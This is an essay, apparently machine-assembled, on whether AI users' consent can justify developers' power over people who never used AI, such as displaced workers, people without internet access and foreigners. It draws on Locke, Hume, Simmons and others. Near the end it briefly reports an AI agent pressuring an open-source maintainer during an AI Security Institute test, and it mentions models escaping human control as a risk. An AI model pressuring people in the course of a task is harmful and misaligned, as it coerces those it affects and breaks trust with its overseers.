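# Consent and People Who Never Chose to Use Advanced AI: Non-Users, Displaced Workers and Foreigners

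## Who is affected by advanced AI without having used it?

Consent gives another person a permission or right they did not already have. A patient who agrees to an operation makes it permissible for the surgeon to cut. Political philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century over whether something similar could explain why some people may rule others, and the same question now arises about a few companies. The developers of the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decide how those systems behave, when to release them and how quickly to build the next ones. Their decisions affect many people who have never used a chatbot. A non-user is a person who has never chosen to use an AI product, including someone who encounters AI only because an employer, a company or the state uses it.

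Non-users have not agreed to anything by using a product. But leaders of AI companies sometimes point to their users when asked who should decide about AI, so it matters what those users could have agreed to, and on whose behalf.

### The argument from use

At the TED conference on 11 April 2025, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had granted him, or anyone, the moral authority to build a technology that could reshape the destiny of the species. One of OpenAI's models had generated the question when Anderson asked it for the most penetrating one he could put to Altman. In the transcript that The Singju Post published, Altman first turns the question back on Anderson. When Anderson rephrases it, Altman talks about OpenAI's mission and record, admits to mistakes, and does not mention what users want.

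Altman mentioned users later, when Anderson asked whether he would attend a small summit of ethicists and technologists to agree on safety lines for the whole world. He accepted, answering "Of course" in Coconote's transcript, but added that he was "much more interested in what our hundreds of millions of users want". He said AI can talk to everybody on Earth and OpenAI could learn from it what people collectively value, which he preferred to leaving decisions to a few people in a room. VentureBeat (2025) took the remark to be about who should set the guardrails on AI products, which is the natural reading. Altman's own example was the image generator, whose limits OpenAI had loosened because users wanted looser ones and the company could not point to real-world harm.

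Altman went further that September in an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Fortune (2025) reported that he aimed to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view". In the fuller transcript in The Singju Post, he moved from users to everybody else, saying that his role was to reflect the preferences of humanity, "for now, of our user base and eventually of humanity".

None of this is yet a claim about consent. Learning what people want is a different thing from getting their permission, and a survey in which most patients favour an operation does not license anyone to cut. But a person who wants user numbers to justify a developer's power needs an argument like the following, which may be called the argument from use:

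1. Hundreds of millions of people use a developer's products.
2. They do so by choice.
3. Whoever uses a product by choice consents to the way the developer runs it.
4. Whoever consents to the way the developer runs the product also consents to the developer's power over how AI develops.
5. So the users consent to the developer's power over how AI develops.

To reach non-users the argument needs one more premise, that the users are numerous and varied enough to stand for everyone.

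The number of users is a matter of fact. Whether they chose to use the product is mostly a matter of fact too, though people whose employers require it did not choose. Whether use amounts to consent depends on what counts as consenting by conduct, and philosophers attach conditions to that. The step from accepting the product to accepting the direction of the whole technology looks much harder to defend. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has accepted, at most, some rules for using ChatGPT. Altman's "eventually" does not close this gap. If everyone alive signed up tomorrow, a developer would no longer need the premise that users stand for everyone, but it would still have to show that people who wanted a recipe had agreed to superhuman AI.

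### How many people the count leaves out

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. The figure had passed one billion only in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The world population is a little over eight billion, so roughly one person in seven is counted as a weekly user and about seven billion people are not. Far fewer people pay, with dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reporting more than 100 million subscribers, or about one person in eighty.

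OpenAI's own user figures deserve some care. On the TED stage, Altman gave the number of weekly users as 500 million, about 6% of humanity, but also said that something like 10% of the world used OpenAI's systems "a lot". *Sam Altman says '10% of the world now uses our systems'* (Nolan, 2025) converted that percentage to approximately 800 million people, which is 300 million more than the weekly figure Altman gave in the same conversation.

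Even an exact count of ChatGPT's weekly users would not be a count of AI users. It would leave out people who use only a rival chatbot or who open ChatGPT once a month, and it would include employees who use it because their managers insist. The rivals' share of users can't be worked out from OpenAI's published comparisons either, because these measure visits and usage time, and one heavy user can account for a lot of both. When OpenAI's own weekly count was a little over 900 million, it claimed six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, and four times the total usage time of all other AI apps combined.

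Even on the generous assumption that rival products had another 1.2 billion weekly users, none of whom had ever used ChatGPT, about 5.8 billion people, roughly 70% of humanity, would not be weekly users of any of these products. Some of them have tried a chatbot and stopped, so the number who have never used one is lower. That number can't be calculated from these figures, but it is surely in the billions, since roughly two billion people have no internet connection and very few of them can have chosen an AI product.

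The share of people who don't use ChatGPT may shrink as it grows. The Free Press Journal reported that Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, put recent growth at about 100 million users a month. At that pace, OpenAI would need almost six years to sign up everyone else, including infants and people without electricity. That is a long time to hold power based on consent that people are expected to give later.

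Many non-users are affected by AI because they need something from an institution that uses it. A hiring system may rank a job applicant before any person reads her letter. Altman told Carlson that he suspected a lot of people in the military were asking ChatGPT for advice. If he is right, military decisions shaped by ChatGPT may affect people who have never used it.

People who avoid AI can still be affected by it. When Anderson raised the dangers of AI agents, programs that act on the internet for their users, Altman pointed out that nobody has to use one, since you can call the restaurant and read out your card number. Anderson replied that he could make that choice and someone else could still send an agent out to rewrite the internet. Altman largely agreed, saying that some people would be comfortable with agents and others would not, and that AI systems were going to be clicking around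 the internet regardless.

### Three people

Three groups have the clearest grounds for complaint, and an imagined person can stand for each.

A freelance translator in Porto can serve as an example of a displaced worker. Her income has collapsed since her agencies moved to machine translation with a quick human check. She has never used a chatbot, and using one would hardly have helped her.

AI developers may expose people who have never used AI to catastrophic risk. If somebody used a model to help make a new pathogen, for example, the disease could reach a farmer in the Bolivian highlands who has no internet connection and no opinion about AI, just as it could reach an engineer in San Francisco.

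Advanced AI can also affect citizens of countries that have no say over its foreign developers. One example is a nurse in Nairobi whose hospital is thinking of buying AI systems from companies governed by American law. She votes in Kenya, so her vote cannot change that law.

These groups overlap. The farmer is also a foreigner to American developers, and a pandemic would threaten the translator too. Each person illustrates one complaint, whether losing a livelihood, facing a danger they did not choose, or having no vote.

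### Power, authority and legitimacy

Anderson's question was about moral authority, which is easy to confuse with power or legitimacy. *Power* is the ability to change what other people can do or what happens to them, whether or not they agree. A mugger has power, and Altman describes having a good deal of it himself. He told Carlson that he loses sleep because very small decisions about how a model behaves affect hundreds of millions of people. *Authority* is a right to decide for others, which they ought to respect. Players should accept a referee's call even when they think it is wrong, because she has authority on the pitch. Power has *legitimacy* when it is morally permissible to hold and exercise it. Using power well does not make it legitimate, since a usurper may govern kindly, and neither does popularity, since crowds have cheered usurpers.

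By these definitions, neither of Altman's two replies at TED explains why OpenAI is entitled to make decisions that could endanger the farmer. OpenAI's safety record and its success in putting good tools into many hands are relevant to how well it uses its power. What hundreds of millions of users want is relevant, at best, to how popular its choices are. Both matter a great deal, and a developer with a bad record and no users would be in a worse position. Altman did tell Carlson that he was the person to hold accountable for how ChatGPT behaves, since he or the board could overrule his staff. That identifies who has the power, but the farmer still has no way to hold anyone accountable.

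### Three relations to a developer

An AI developer can affect a person in at least three ways: it can set rules for her, expose her to risk, or change the market or society she lives in. Consent plays a different role in each case, but people tend to ask whether the public has consented to AI as though it were a single thing.

Users know a developer as the company that sets the rules. OpenAI's Model Spec lays down how its models should behave, including which requests they refuse, how they treat moral questions and what they do when a teenager talks about suicide. Consent here is meant to *confer authority*. A person who joins a chess club takes on rules that she had no reason to follow before, and the committee gains a right to apply them to her. If a ChatGPT user has really agreed to the terms and can leave without much loss, OpenAI may gain a similar right over her use of ChatGPT. The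 argument from use is most plausible here, but it covers only people who have agreed, just as the chess committee has no authority over people who play in the park. Non-users can still come under a developer's rules. If a benefits office replaces its counter staff with a chatbot, a claimant has to deal with whatever the developer has allowed the chatbot to do, even though she never chose to use it.

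People ordinarily have a claim that others not endanger them without good reason, and consent to risk has to waive that claim. A boxer waives his when he steps into the ring, but he does not agree to take orders from his opponent. Waiving a claim is therefore separate from granting authority, even when one signature does both. A person can waive only her own claim, so 1.2 billion users cannot waive the farmer's.

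At TED, Altman named bioterror, cyberattacks, and self-improving models that slip out of human control as dangers. He defended to Carlson the rule that ChatGPT should not help people build bioweapons. That rule restricts users, and a curious biologist might want it looser, but most of the people it protects are not party to the conversation, and no amount of user feedback could settle for them how much danger they should bear. Anderson asked Altman whether he would press a button that would probably give his baby son a marvellous life but had a 10% chance of destroying the child. Altman said no, and added that he did not feel he was doing anything like that in his work. He therefore rejected the comparison and did not defend taking such a gamble with someone else's life. The exchange did not settle how large the real risk is, or whether a smaller one would need anyone's permission.

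OpenAI already treats outsiders' consent as necessary in one part of its business. Altman told Anderson that the image generator refuses requests for pictures in the style of a named living artist, and he liked the idea of letting artists opt in for a share of the revenue. The rule protects artists whether or not they are customers. OpenAI behaves as if each artist has a claim over her own style that only she can waive. It would be odd to give a painter's style this protection and the farmer's life none.

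The translator's loss may be a different kind of case. When a new café takes half of an old one's customers, the old owner suffers a real harm, yet most people think the newcomer didn't need his permission. He had no right to their continued business. If everyone who stood to lose from a change in the market could veto it, nobody could open a café. Social influence often works the same way. Fortune reported that Altman has noticed ChatGPT's cadence and frequent em dashes turning up in human writing, but a reader who finds this tiresome has no right to demand that other people punctuate differently. In such cases consent *may not be needed*, and its absence then proves less than critics of the developers might hope. This is uncertain for the translator, because a handful of companies that set out to automate most office work are not obviously like a café. Somebody may also owe her help even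 if nobody needed her permission.

One person can be affected in all three ways at once. If the Nairobi hospital buys an American system to sort its patients, the developer's rules will govern part of the nurse's working day. She bears the same catastrophic risks as everyone else, and if the system does well, the hospital may hire fewer nurses. She could accept the rules by staying in her job, still have a claim against being endangered, and have no veto over hiring. A single yes or no from her would therefore not settle what the developer may do.

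## Can not using AI, or not protesting, count as consent?

A customer who orders a meal agrees to pay for it without saying so. Philosophers call this tacit consent, meaning consent given by conduct or silence. If most people have consented to their governments at all, they must have done so tacitly, since few have sworn allegiance. The argument from use also depends on tacit consent, because people who sign up to ChatGPT don't declare that OpenAI may decide how AI develops. A defender of the developers might try to extend the idea to people who have never used AI but have never objected to it either.

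### Locke's highway

The classic account of tacit consent is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that people are naturally free and that only a person's own consent can put her under a government, so he had to explain how governments could have authority over the many people who had never agreed to it. In §119 he answered that anyone who has "possessions, or enjoyment" of any part of a country tacitly consents to obey its laws. This includes people who own land there, lodge there for a week or merely travel on the highway.

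According to §120, the founders put their land under the commonwealth's jurisdiction when they joined it, and whoever later inherits, buys or rents that land takes it on the same condition. Under §121, the obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of the land, so a landowner who has never expressly joined can sell up and leave, while someone who has expressly joined normally remains a subject for good. Tacit consent also doesn't make anyone a member, because membership takes an express promise. In §122, a foreigner who lives quietly under a country's laws all his life owes them obedience but is still a foreigner.

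If Locke's reasoning about land is applied to an AI product, someone who opens ChatGPT ought to follow the developer's rules while she uses it, and her obligation ends when she closes her account. The farmer in Bolivia has never used the product, and so has enjoyed nothing that could create an obligation. The same is true of the translator in Porto, because her agencies use the machine translation and she does not.

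A harder case is the benefits claimant who has to use a chatbot. Locke's test is so broad that she might count as consenting to the chatbot's rules while she types. But she is using a public service, which belongs to the state and not to the developer, and even if she did consent, her obligation would end when she closed the chat.

Locke also wrote that tacit consent reaches as far as anyone's "very being" within a government's territories. Perhaps AI is now so widespread that everyone lives within its territory. Mack's chapter on Locke, *The Obligation to Obey Legislation and Its Radical Limits*, gives a reason to doubt that consent would matter even then. Mack imagines that Abe invites Bea to his house, where she promptly takes off all her clothes. Abe tells her to dress if she wants to stay. He may set that condition because the house is his, whether or not Bea has consented to his authority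 over guests. Mack argues that if a government really has rights over its territory, its authority there comes entirely from those rights rather than from consent.

On this view, OpenAI can set conditions for using its servers because it owns them. It doesn't own Porto's labour market or the air over the Andes, so it can't set conditions for being there.

### Hume's sleeping passenger

David Hume gave the best-known reply to Locke in *Of the Original Contract*. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. To say that the peasant consents by staying, Hume wrote, is like saying that a man freely consents to a captain's rule by staying on the ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

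A person who wants to get away from advanced AI is worse off than Hume's peasant, who could move to another country if he had enough money and knew the language. That person can move too, but a pandemic caused by someone's misuse of a model could still reach them there.

Hume also held that a man can give implied consent only where he "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". Subjects who believe they owed allegiance from birth don't consent by staying at home, because they don't think they have anything to decide. Plenty of people probably think about AI this way, and its developers sometimes encourage them. If Altman's TED appearance convinced someone that AI agents were coming regardless, her silence afterwards would not count as consent on Hume's test, because she would believe that her choice made no difference.

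Hume did allow that residence could sometimes amount to consent. His "truest" example was a foreigner who knows a country's ruler and laws before settling there. The nearest equivalent in AI is a customer who reads the terms before signing up, and there is no obvious equivalent among non-users.

### When silence is consent

Silence does sometimes express agreement. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, describes a board meeting at which the chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented, Simmons thinks, and they now have to turn up on Tuesday. He sets five conditions that a situation must meet before silence can work like this:

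1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the silent person knows it.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period for objecting, and she knows how to object.
3. She can tell when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely bad consequences for her.

If the chairman asked objectors to signal by cutting off an arm at the elbow, or if tradition required them to do a perfect back handspring, the members' silence would not count as consent. But according to Simmons, a member who keeps quiet because the chairman makes her nervous, or because he might not give her a lift to the station afterwards, has still consented.

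The farmer would meet almost none of these conditions. A fairer test would be an engineer in San Francisco who follows AI closely, has always stubbornly refused to use chatbots, and has never criticized AI in public.

She knows a great deal about the subject, but nobody has told her that keeping quiet would give a developer permission to do anything. The board members heard a proposal and a call for objections, whereas she has heard product announcements. She votes in elections, but there she is choosing who represents her, not answering a question about superhuman AI. There has also been no definite period for objecting, so if she decides to object next spring, it would be strange to tell her she is too late.

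She does better on the means of objecting, since she can write to her representative, join a march or sign an open letter in a few minutes. But the board members were answering the person who needed their permission. If the chairman had already decided to move the meeting whatever anybody said, asking for objections would have been a formality, and he would have learned very little from silence. Simmons does not discuss this case, but that conclusion seems to follow from his requirement that there be an accepted means of dissent. A protest outside a developer's office expresses disagreement, but it doesn't withhold permission unless the developer treats it as doing so.

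The engineer would also risk little by objecting. Some colleagues might find her tiresome, which is about as bad as losing the lift to the station. Employees of AI companies and citizens of countries that jail protesters have more to fear. Still, many people could object to AI at little risk, and critics of the developers should acknowledge this. The main reason the engineer's silence isn't consent is that nobody asked for her consent.

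Her refusal to use a chatbot is even weaker evidence of consent. If using a product means agreeing to something, then not using it should mean declining. But not using it may not reflect a decision at all. The engineer abstains on principle and the farmer has no internet connection, and an observer who knew only that neither had an account could not tell them apart.

The engineer may still benefit from AI, perhaps because it helped somebody develop the drug she takes. Simmons thinks Locke was wrong about cases like this. Enjoying a benefit is not normally a sign of consent, because people don't normally do it to give permission. It might still create an obligation, as joining a baseball game may oblige a player to accept the umpire's calls, but that obligation would come from fairness or gratitude. The engineer may owe somebody thanks for the drug, and perhaps even a share of its costs, but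 taking it doesn't give anyone permission to endanger her.

### Does staying put amount to agreeing?

Most political philosophers have given up on consent by residence, largely because of Simmons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) says that Locke seems to stretch tacit consent too far. But Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, argues that critics dismissed the idea too quickly. If he is right, we should reconsider whether the engineer's silence counts as consent.

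Puryear first argues that people can consent without intending to. At a port terminal in Barbados, he read a sign saying that anyone who entered was consenting to a search. He went in only because he wanted to get to Bridgetown, but he had plainly agreed to be searched. He also adapts an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer. The host of a party announces that guests who stay past ten consent to his charging their credit cards for the cleaning. A guest who hears this gets caught up in a conversation and accidentally stays past ten, but the host may still charge her.

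She also does not have to know that she is consenting, as long as she should have known. Puryear says that educated adults understand that they come under another country's laws when they enter it, and that it is a small step from there to seeing that they accept their own country's laws by staying.

Puryear replies to Hume with another of Locke's examples, a man who wakes in a locked room with somebody he has been longing to see. The man can't leave, but he stays voluntarily because he wants to stay. Puryear thinks most residents of liberal democracies are like this man. He guesses that probably fewer than ten percent of people in the United States would rather live elsewhere but can't.

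This does weaken the complaint that nobody can escape from AI. If Hume's passenger wakes up happy to be at sea, he stays on board because he wants to, not because he would drown if he left. Nearly everyone likewise wants to go on living in the world, with or without AI.

But that desire isn't enough for consent. A woman who loves her village and would never leave it has not thereby agreed to the chemical plant upstream. Puryear's theory also requires that people know, or should know, what their staying commits them to, and this condition isn't met for AI. The port had a sign, and a traveller knows that France has laws and that French police will apply them to her. But there is no general understanding that living in the same world as OpenAI means accepting its decisions, so the engineer can't be at fault for not knowing of one.

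The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also defined consent without requiring an intention to consent. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, he thought that people consent when they act, or fail to act, in the belief that this will change what somebody else is permitted or obliged to do. Probably no one has ignored a chatbot in that belief, so ignoring one is unlikely to count as consent under Raz's definition.

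A developer could not create the missing convention just by announcing it. Suppose OpenAI put up a notice saying that everyone who remained on Earth after 1 January would be consenting to its next training run. People would not take it seriously, and the party example helps to explain why. The host can set terms for staying past ten because it is his house. If a stranger announced the same terms to everyone in the street, the people who stayed there would owe him nothing.

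Puryear's argument is also about consent to a state's lawful actions. One could argue that a developer operating within American law benefits indirectly from American residents' consent. Even if that were right, it would not show that the nurse in Nairobi has consented, because the nurse does not live in the United States and so has not chosen to stay there.

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, makes a more modest claim by reading Locke as a lawyer might and treating tacit consent as a "reasonable (but rebuttable) presumption of actual consent". Courts rely on presumptions when they must decide something without full evidence, and drop them when the evidence points the other way. To presume consent to AI, we would need some reason to believe that most people who say nothing have actually agreed, and the others would need a way to say that they haven't. The engineer could at least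 write to the newspapers, but it isn't clear where the farmer could object.

Di Nucci, in *Consent ain't anything*, puts more weight on silence than either of them. He argues that the absence of dissent is enough for consent, provided that people can dissent and are in a fair position to know what is going on. On his view, consent is neither an attitude nor an action. A father lies on the sofa watching football while his teenage daughter gets ready to go out. He half hears her plans and forms no opinion of them, but he would speak up if he heard something he didn't like. Di Nucci counts this as consent, which seems right.

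Di Nucci sets political obligation aside and applies his view to organ donation, where some countries treat everyone who has not opted out as a donor. In his example, Austrian newspapers carry a coupon that readers can cut out and send in to opt out. The father can also dissent, since his daughter will presumably listen if he objects. But an individual farmer can't opt out of a pandemic, because a risk that falls on everybody can't come with individual opt-outs. The creators of such a risk therefore can't treat people's failure to opt out as consent.

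The donation figures that Di Nucci cites also suggest that we shouldn't read too much into silence. In one comparison, the Netherlands had the highest rate among countries where donors must opt in, with 27.5% of people registered. Sweden had the lowest rate among countries where people must opt out, but 85.9% still counted as donors. Swedes are probably not three times as willing to donate as the Dutch. Most people in both countries seem to have done nothing, and the default determined whether that counted as agreeing to donate.

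### Has the public acquiesced?

Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, applies this way of thinking to politics again. He defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, without mentioning residence, and argues that it can be a key part of a theory of legitimacy. Of these theories, his is the closest to what people mean when they say the public has gone along with AI. Public acquiescence, in this sense, is the absence of effective public opposition, treated as a sign of consent.

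Some people have actively dissented. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that on 22 October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Its signatories, including Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence*, accused technology companies of going ahead without "broad public consent". The Statement had over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter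 #65* covered it.

Even if silence can count as consent, the people who signed against superintelligence have not been silent. Davis's presumption fails for them, and neither Di Nucci nor Cíbik could count them as consenting. Some of them must use ChatGPT, and the argument from use implies that they agreed to what they signed against.

Fifty thousand people are about one in 160,000 of the world's population, so counting every missing signature as consent would put more than 99.99% of humanity, including infants, on the developers' side. But in a comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post linking to the text, Greg Colbourn quoted poll findings that 64% of people thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and that only 5% supported the status quo.

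Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, attributes the polling to the organisers of the Statement, who were campaigning for a ban. Colbourn's quotation describes the status quo as "fast, unregulated development", which few people would find appealing. A neutral pollster might well find more than 5% on the developers' side. Mowshowitz also summarises the result as 64% agreement with the Statement. That isn't quite the same thing, because a person can want proof of safety but be content to leave the decision to scientists, without asking for public buy-in.

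Silence would seem poor evidence of approval even if the poll's result were much less lopsided. In a country as small as Iceland, 64% of adults would be nearly 200,000 people, several times the number of signatories worldwide. So if the poll is even roughly right about any sizeable country, nearly everyone who holds this view has not signed. In Review of Democracy's *Listening for Silences* (2023), the political theorist Michael Freeden observes that silence can mean tacit consent, but also holding back or simmering resentment. It can also mean that a person has never thought about the matter.

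Even when the public accepts an outcome happily, it may never have had the chance to refuse. Hume's example was the English Revolution of 1688, in which, as he tells it, a majority in a group of seven hundred men settled the succession to the throne for nearly ten million people. He did not doubt that most of the ten million "acquiesced willingly", but they had not been given the choice, and the new government punished those who refused to submit.

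A more favourable poll would not fill this gap. Simmons distinguishes consent as an attitude of approval from consent as an act, and says that only the act changes anybody's rights. Someone who tells a pollster that she feels good about AI has therefore not given a developer permission. Di Nucci disagrees with Simmons about silence but agrees about approval, and points out that voters put a party into government by voting for it, not merely by liking it.

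People who were never polled have done even less to consent than those who answered. A survey with representative samples from every country would be much better evidence of what people think, and governments should take it seriously. But even if it found that nine in ten Kenyans were enthusiastic about AI, a nurse in Nairobi who wasn't surveyed would not have expressed an opinion, let alone agreed to anything.

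This is a difficulty for the Statement too, because "strong public buy-in" could mean widespread approval or actual permission, and a poll can establish only approval. The Statement does change the default, since under its proposed prohibition a silent public would count as not yet having agreed. But if buy-in means a large majority in surveys, some people would still have agreed to nothing, and somebody would have to explain why the majority could decide for them.

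An unfavourable poll is not a refusal either. The 64% did not refuse on behalf of everyone else, and most of them were probably not trying to forbid anything. But a person who has a claim keeps it until she gives it up, so she does not need to refuse. If the farmer has a claim against being put in danger, it holds whether or not the farmer has ever heard of AI. If a developer needs nobody's permission, however, hostile opinion does not create a veto, just as the old café owner had none over the new café.

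## Can users consent for people who do not use AI?

Opening a ChatGPT account might count as consent. But even if all 1.2 billion of OpenAI's weekly users had agreed to its power over how AI develops, with full knowledge of what that meant, a farmer in Bolivia who doesn't use AI would have agreed to nothing. A defender of OpenAI would still have to explain how other people's agreement could make it permissible to endanger the farmer.

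### What one person can give away

Simmons's definition of consent limits what a person can consent to. In a 1976 article that *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quotes, he wrote that a person who consents gives somebody else a right to act in "areas where only the consenter is normally free to act". A woman can let her neighbour park in her driveway, where normally only she may park, but not in the driveway across the road, because she was never free to park there herself.

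Suppose a quarrying firm wants to store explosives in a shed near ten houses, close enough that an accident would destroy them all. The firm offers each household free heating in return for signed consent, and nine of the ten sign.

Each household began with its own claim against this danger. When the first household signs, it gives up its claim, so the firm no longer wrongs that household by endangering it. The other nine households keep their claims, because the first household was never free to decide what might blow up the house next door. Each later household that signs also gives up only its own claim, so the tenth household still has its claim after the other nine have signed. The same would be true of the last household if the lane had a billion and one houses and a billion households signed.

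If the tenth household was merely out when the firm called, the firm still lacks its consent, since an unanswered door doesn't meet Simmons's conditions for consent by silence. Nine signatures may make a tenth very likely, but a good guess that someone would agree is not their agreement, and the firm could always call again. In the case of AI the guess would also be a poor one, because people who chose to sign up for a chatbot are hardly a fair sample of attitudes to AI.

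The firm can't divide the danger among the houses. If it could keep a small charge under each house that threatened no other, it could store nine charges with nine signatures. But it has only one shed, so it must either endanger the tenth household or store its explosives elsewhere. Catastrophic risk from AI resembles the shed, since a developer can't arrange for a new pathogen to infect only its customers. The rules that ChatGPT applies in a conversation are more like the separate charges, because one user can often accept them without affecting anybody else.

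The firm might still be justified in going ahead without the tenth household's consent if the danger is too slight for anyone to have a claim against it, or if the firm needs the explosives to clear a boulder that threatens the whole valley. In the second case, the reason it could give the tenth household would be the boulder, not the neighbours' signatures. The signatures do mean that the firm owes such a reason to one household instead of ten. Likewise, a developer with a billion willing users has fewer people to answer to, but it must still answer to everyone else.

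Consent can also change what outsiders have reason to do. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) describes someone who lends her car while she is abroad. A neighbour who sees the borrower about to drive off would normally have reason to stop him, but the owner's consent removes that reason. Similarly, the engineer in San Francisco may have no reason to object on users' behalf to terms they have happily accepted. But the owner's consent does not excuse the borrower if he drives over the neighbour's flower beds.

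People sometimes consent for others. A parent can agree to a child's operation because she is responsible for the child, who can't yet decide, and a lawyer can settle a client's case because the client hired him. A student in Ohio who uses ChatGPT for her essays has no such relationship with the farmer. She doesn't know that the farmer exists, and the farmer is an adult who never appointed her. The same limit applies to people who test AI. In July 2026, an AI agent pressured the maintainer of an open-source software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The testers could not have agreed to that on the maintainer's behalf.

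### Lazar's two objections

Lazar raises the problem of outsiders when he asks whether technology companies could get their authority from our acceptance of their terms and conditions. He thinks the consent we give to digital services today is close to worthless. He is more interested in whether better-informed consent could give companies that authority. He doesn't rule it out, but he is sceptical for two reasons.

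A user's consent can harm other people, and she has no authority to accept that harm on their behalf. Lazar gives the example of shared data. When some people share information about themselves, a company can use it to draw inferences about people who shared nothing. Suppose a few thousand translators in Porto tell a chatbot what they charge and which agencies have dropped them. Whoever holds that data could probably estimate the same facts fairly well for a translator who has never used a chatbot, and her colleagues can't consent to that loss of privacy for her.

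As the case of the new café showed, this objection applies only if the outsider had a claim against bearing the burden. Whether the translator has such a claim is debatable. Translators have always been free to discuss their fees, and a shrewd agency could use what others charge to guess her fees, although a company that does this to millions of people gains a kind of power that the agency never had. The farmer has a much clearer claim against being exposed to a deadly disease. Lazar's objection is therefore strongest where the danger is greatest, and weaker where users only reduce other people's privacy or income.

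His other objection, which he considers more serious, is that consent has moral force only if people have a reasonable alternative to giving it. A person can opt out of the digital world entirely, but he thinks this requires too much personal sacrifice to be a reasonable alternative.

That seems right about the whole digital world but less obviously so about chatbots. Most people who ask ChatGPT for a recipe could use a rival product or a cookbook. An employee whose manager requires her to use it has much less choice, and chatbots could become as hard to avoid as email. If that happens, users' consent will count for less, even with more users.

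For non-users, though, the objection about who bears the burdens of AI matters more. Developers could in principle make refusal easy by offering good alternatives and letting people leave without penalty. Every user's consent would then be free and informed, but users would still be consenting only for themselves. Better consent forms can't fix this, because the people who bear the burdens don't fill in the forms.

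### Do a billion users make a majority?

A defender of the developers could reply that if nine neighbours on the lane with ten houses could never bind the tenth, no community could decide anything without unanimous agreement. Towns build roads that some residents oppose, and people who voted for the losing party still have to pay taxes.

Locke argued in §§95–99 of the *Second Treatise* that each founder of a community has to agree individually to join it, but that once they have joined they are "one body politic" and the majority may decide for the rest. His first reason, in §96, was that a body can move in only one direction at a time and has to go where the greater force carries it, which is the consent of the majority. In §97 he added that joining would mean nothing if each member were still bound only by decisions he agreed with. In §98 he wrote that unanimity would be unattainable in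 practice, because illness and business always keep some people away from an assembly and those who attend will disagree with one another.

A Lockean majority therefore gets its power from an earlier unanimous agreement. The nine neighbours would have such a power if all ten households had formed a residents' association and agreed to settle things by vote. Even then, if the association was set up to keep the lane tidy, the majority might not have the power to approve storing dynamite, because Locke says in §99 that members give the majority the power necessary for the purposes for which they united.

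ChatGPT's users have not formed an association even with one another. Each has a separate agreement with OpenAI, and signing up doesn't oblige them to accept what most other users want. They don't meet, and nobody asks them to vote. Supermarket customers are in much the same position. On Locke's account, then, a majority of users couldn't bind the other users, let alone a farmer who doesn't use ChatGPT.

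Some users and non-users do belong to the same political body. The engineer who refuses to use chatbots is an American citizen, as are millions of people who use them. But the United States makes decisions through elections and laws, not through its citizens' purchases. Even if most Americans bought the same make of car, the country would not have adopted it, and an American who walks to work would not have agreed to breathe its exhaust.

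Users are also too few to consent for everyone else. If all humanity were one body that decided by majority, the weekly users of ChatGPT and its rivals would be a minority, even on a generous count.

Locke also explained why founders don't need everyone else's permission. He wrote in §95 that any number of people may unite because "it injures not the freedom of the rest", who remain as they were. This is a good reason to let people use chatbots without asking their neighbours, but it applies only while outsiders remain as they were. Users can't rely on it to defend an arrangement that puts outsiders in danger.

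As Hume objected, few states began the way Locke described. If majorities bind only people who agreed to join, many living citizens may not be bound by their own parliaments. Most of us find that hard to believe, and we might conclude that majority rule rests on something else, such as giving everyone an equal vote. Lazar takes a democratic view of this kind. But this view wouldn't help the developers, because nobody gave the farmer a vote.

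Other versions of the social contract don't look more promising. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compared AI governance with the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, and found that it fell short of all five. It lacked voluntary agreement under some of the theories, and moral justification or collective authorship of the rules under others. Chung and Schiff are mainly concerned with AI in public administration, so their results don't transfer directly to developers, but they do suggest that the problem isn't specific to Locke. The paper opens with a quote from Altman, who expects "some change required to the social contract". If he means that literally, the parties to the new contract would have to include people who don't use his products.

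### Whom the terms of use bind

Similarly, under contract law's doctrine of privity, a contract gives rights and duties only to the parties who made it. Most exceptions give outsiders rights rather than duties. A father can buy life insurance that pays out to his daughter, and she may be able to enforce it, but he and the insurer can't agree between themselves that she will owe the premiums.

OpenAI's terms of use are a contract with users. They state that users should not rely on ChatGPT's outputs as "a sole source of truth" or as a substitute for professional advice, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*. A user who follows bad medical advice from ChatGPT may have a harder time blaming OpenAI because he accepted that term. His sister has not accepted it, even though she could also fall ill if he gives her the same advice.

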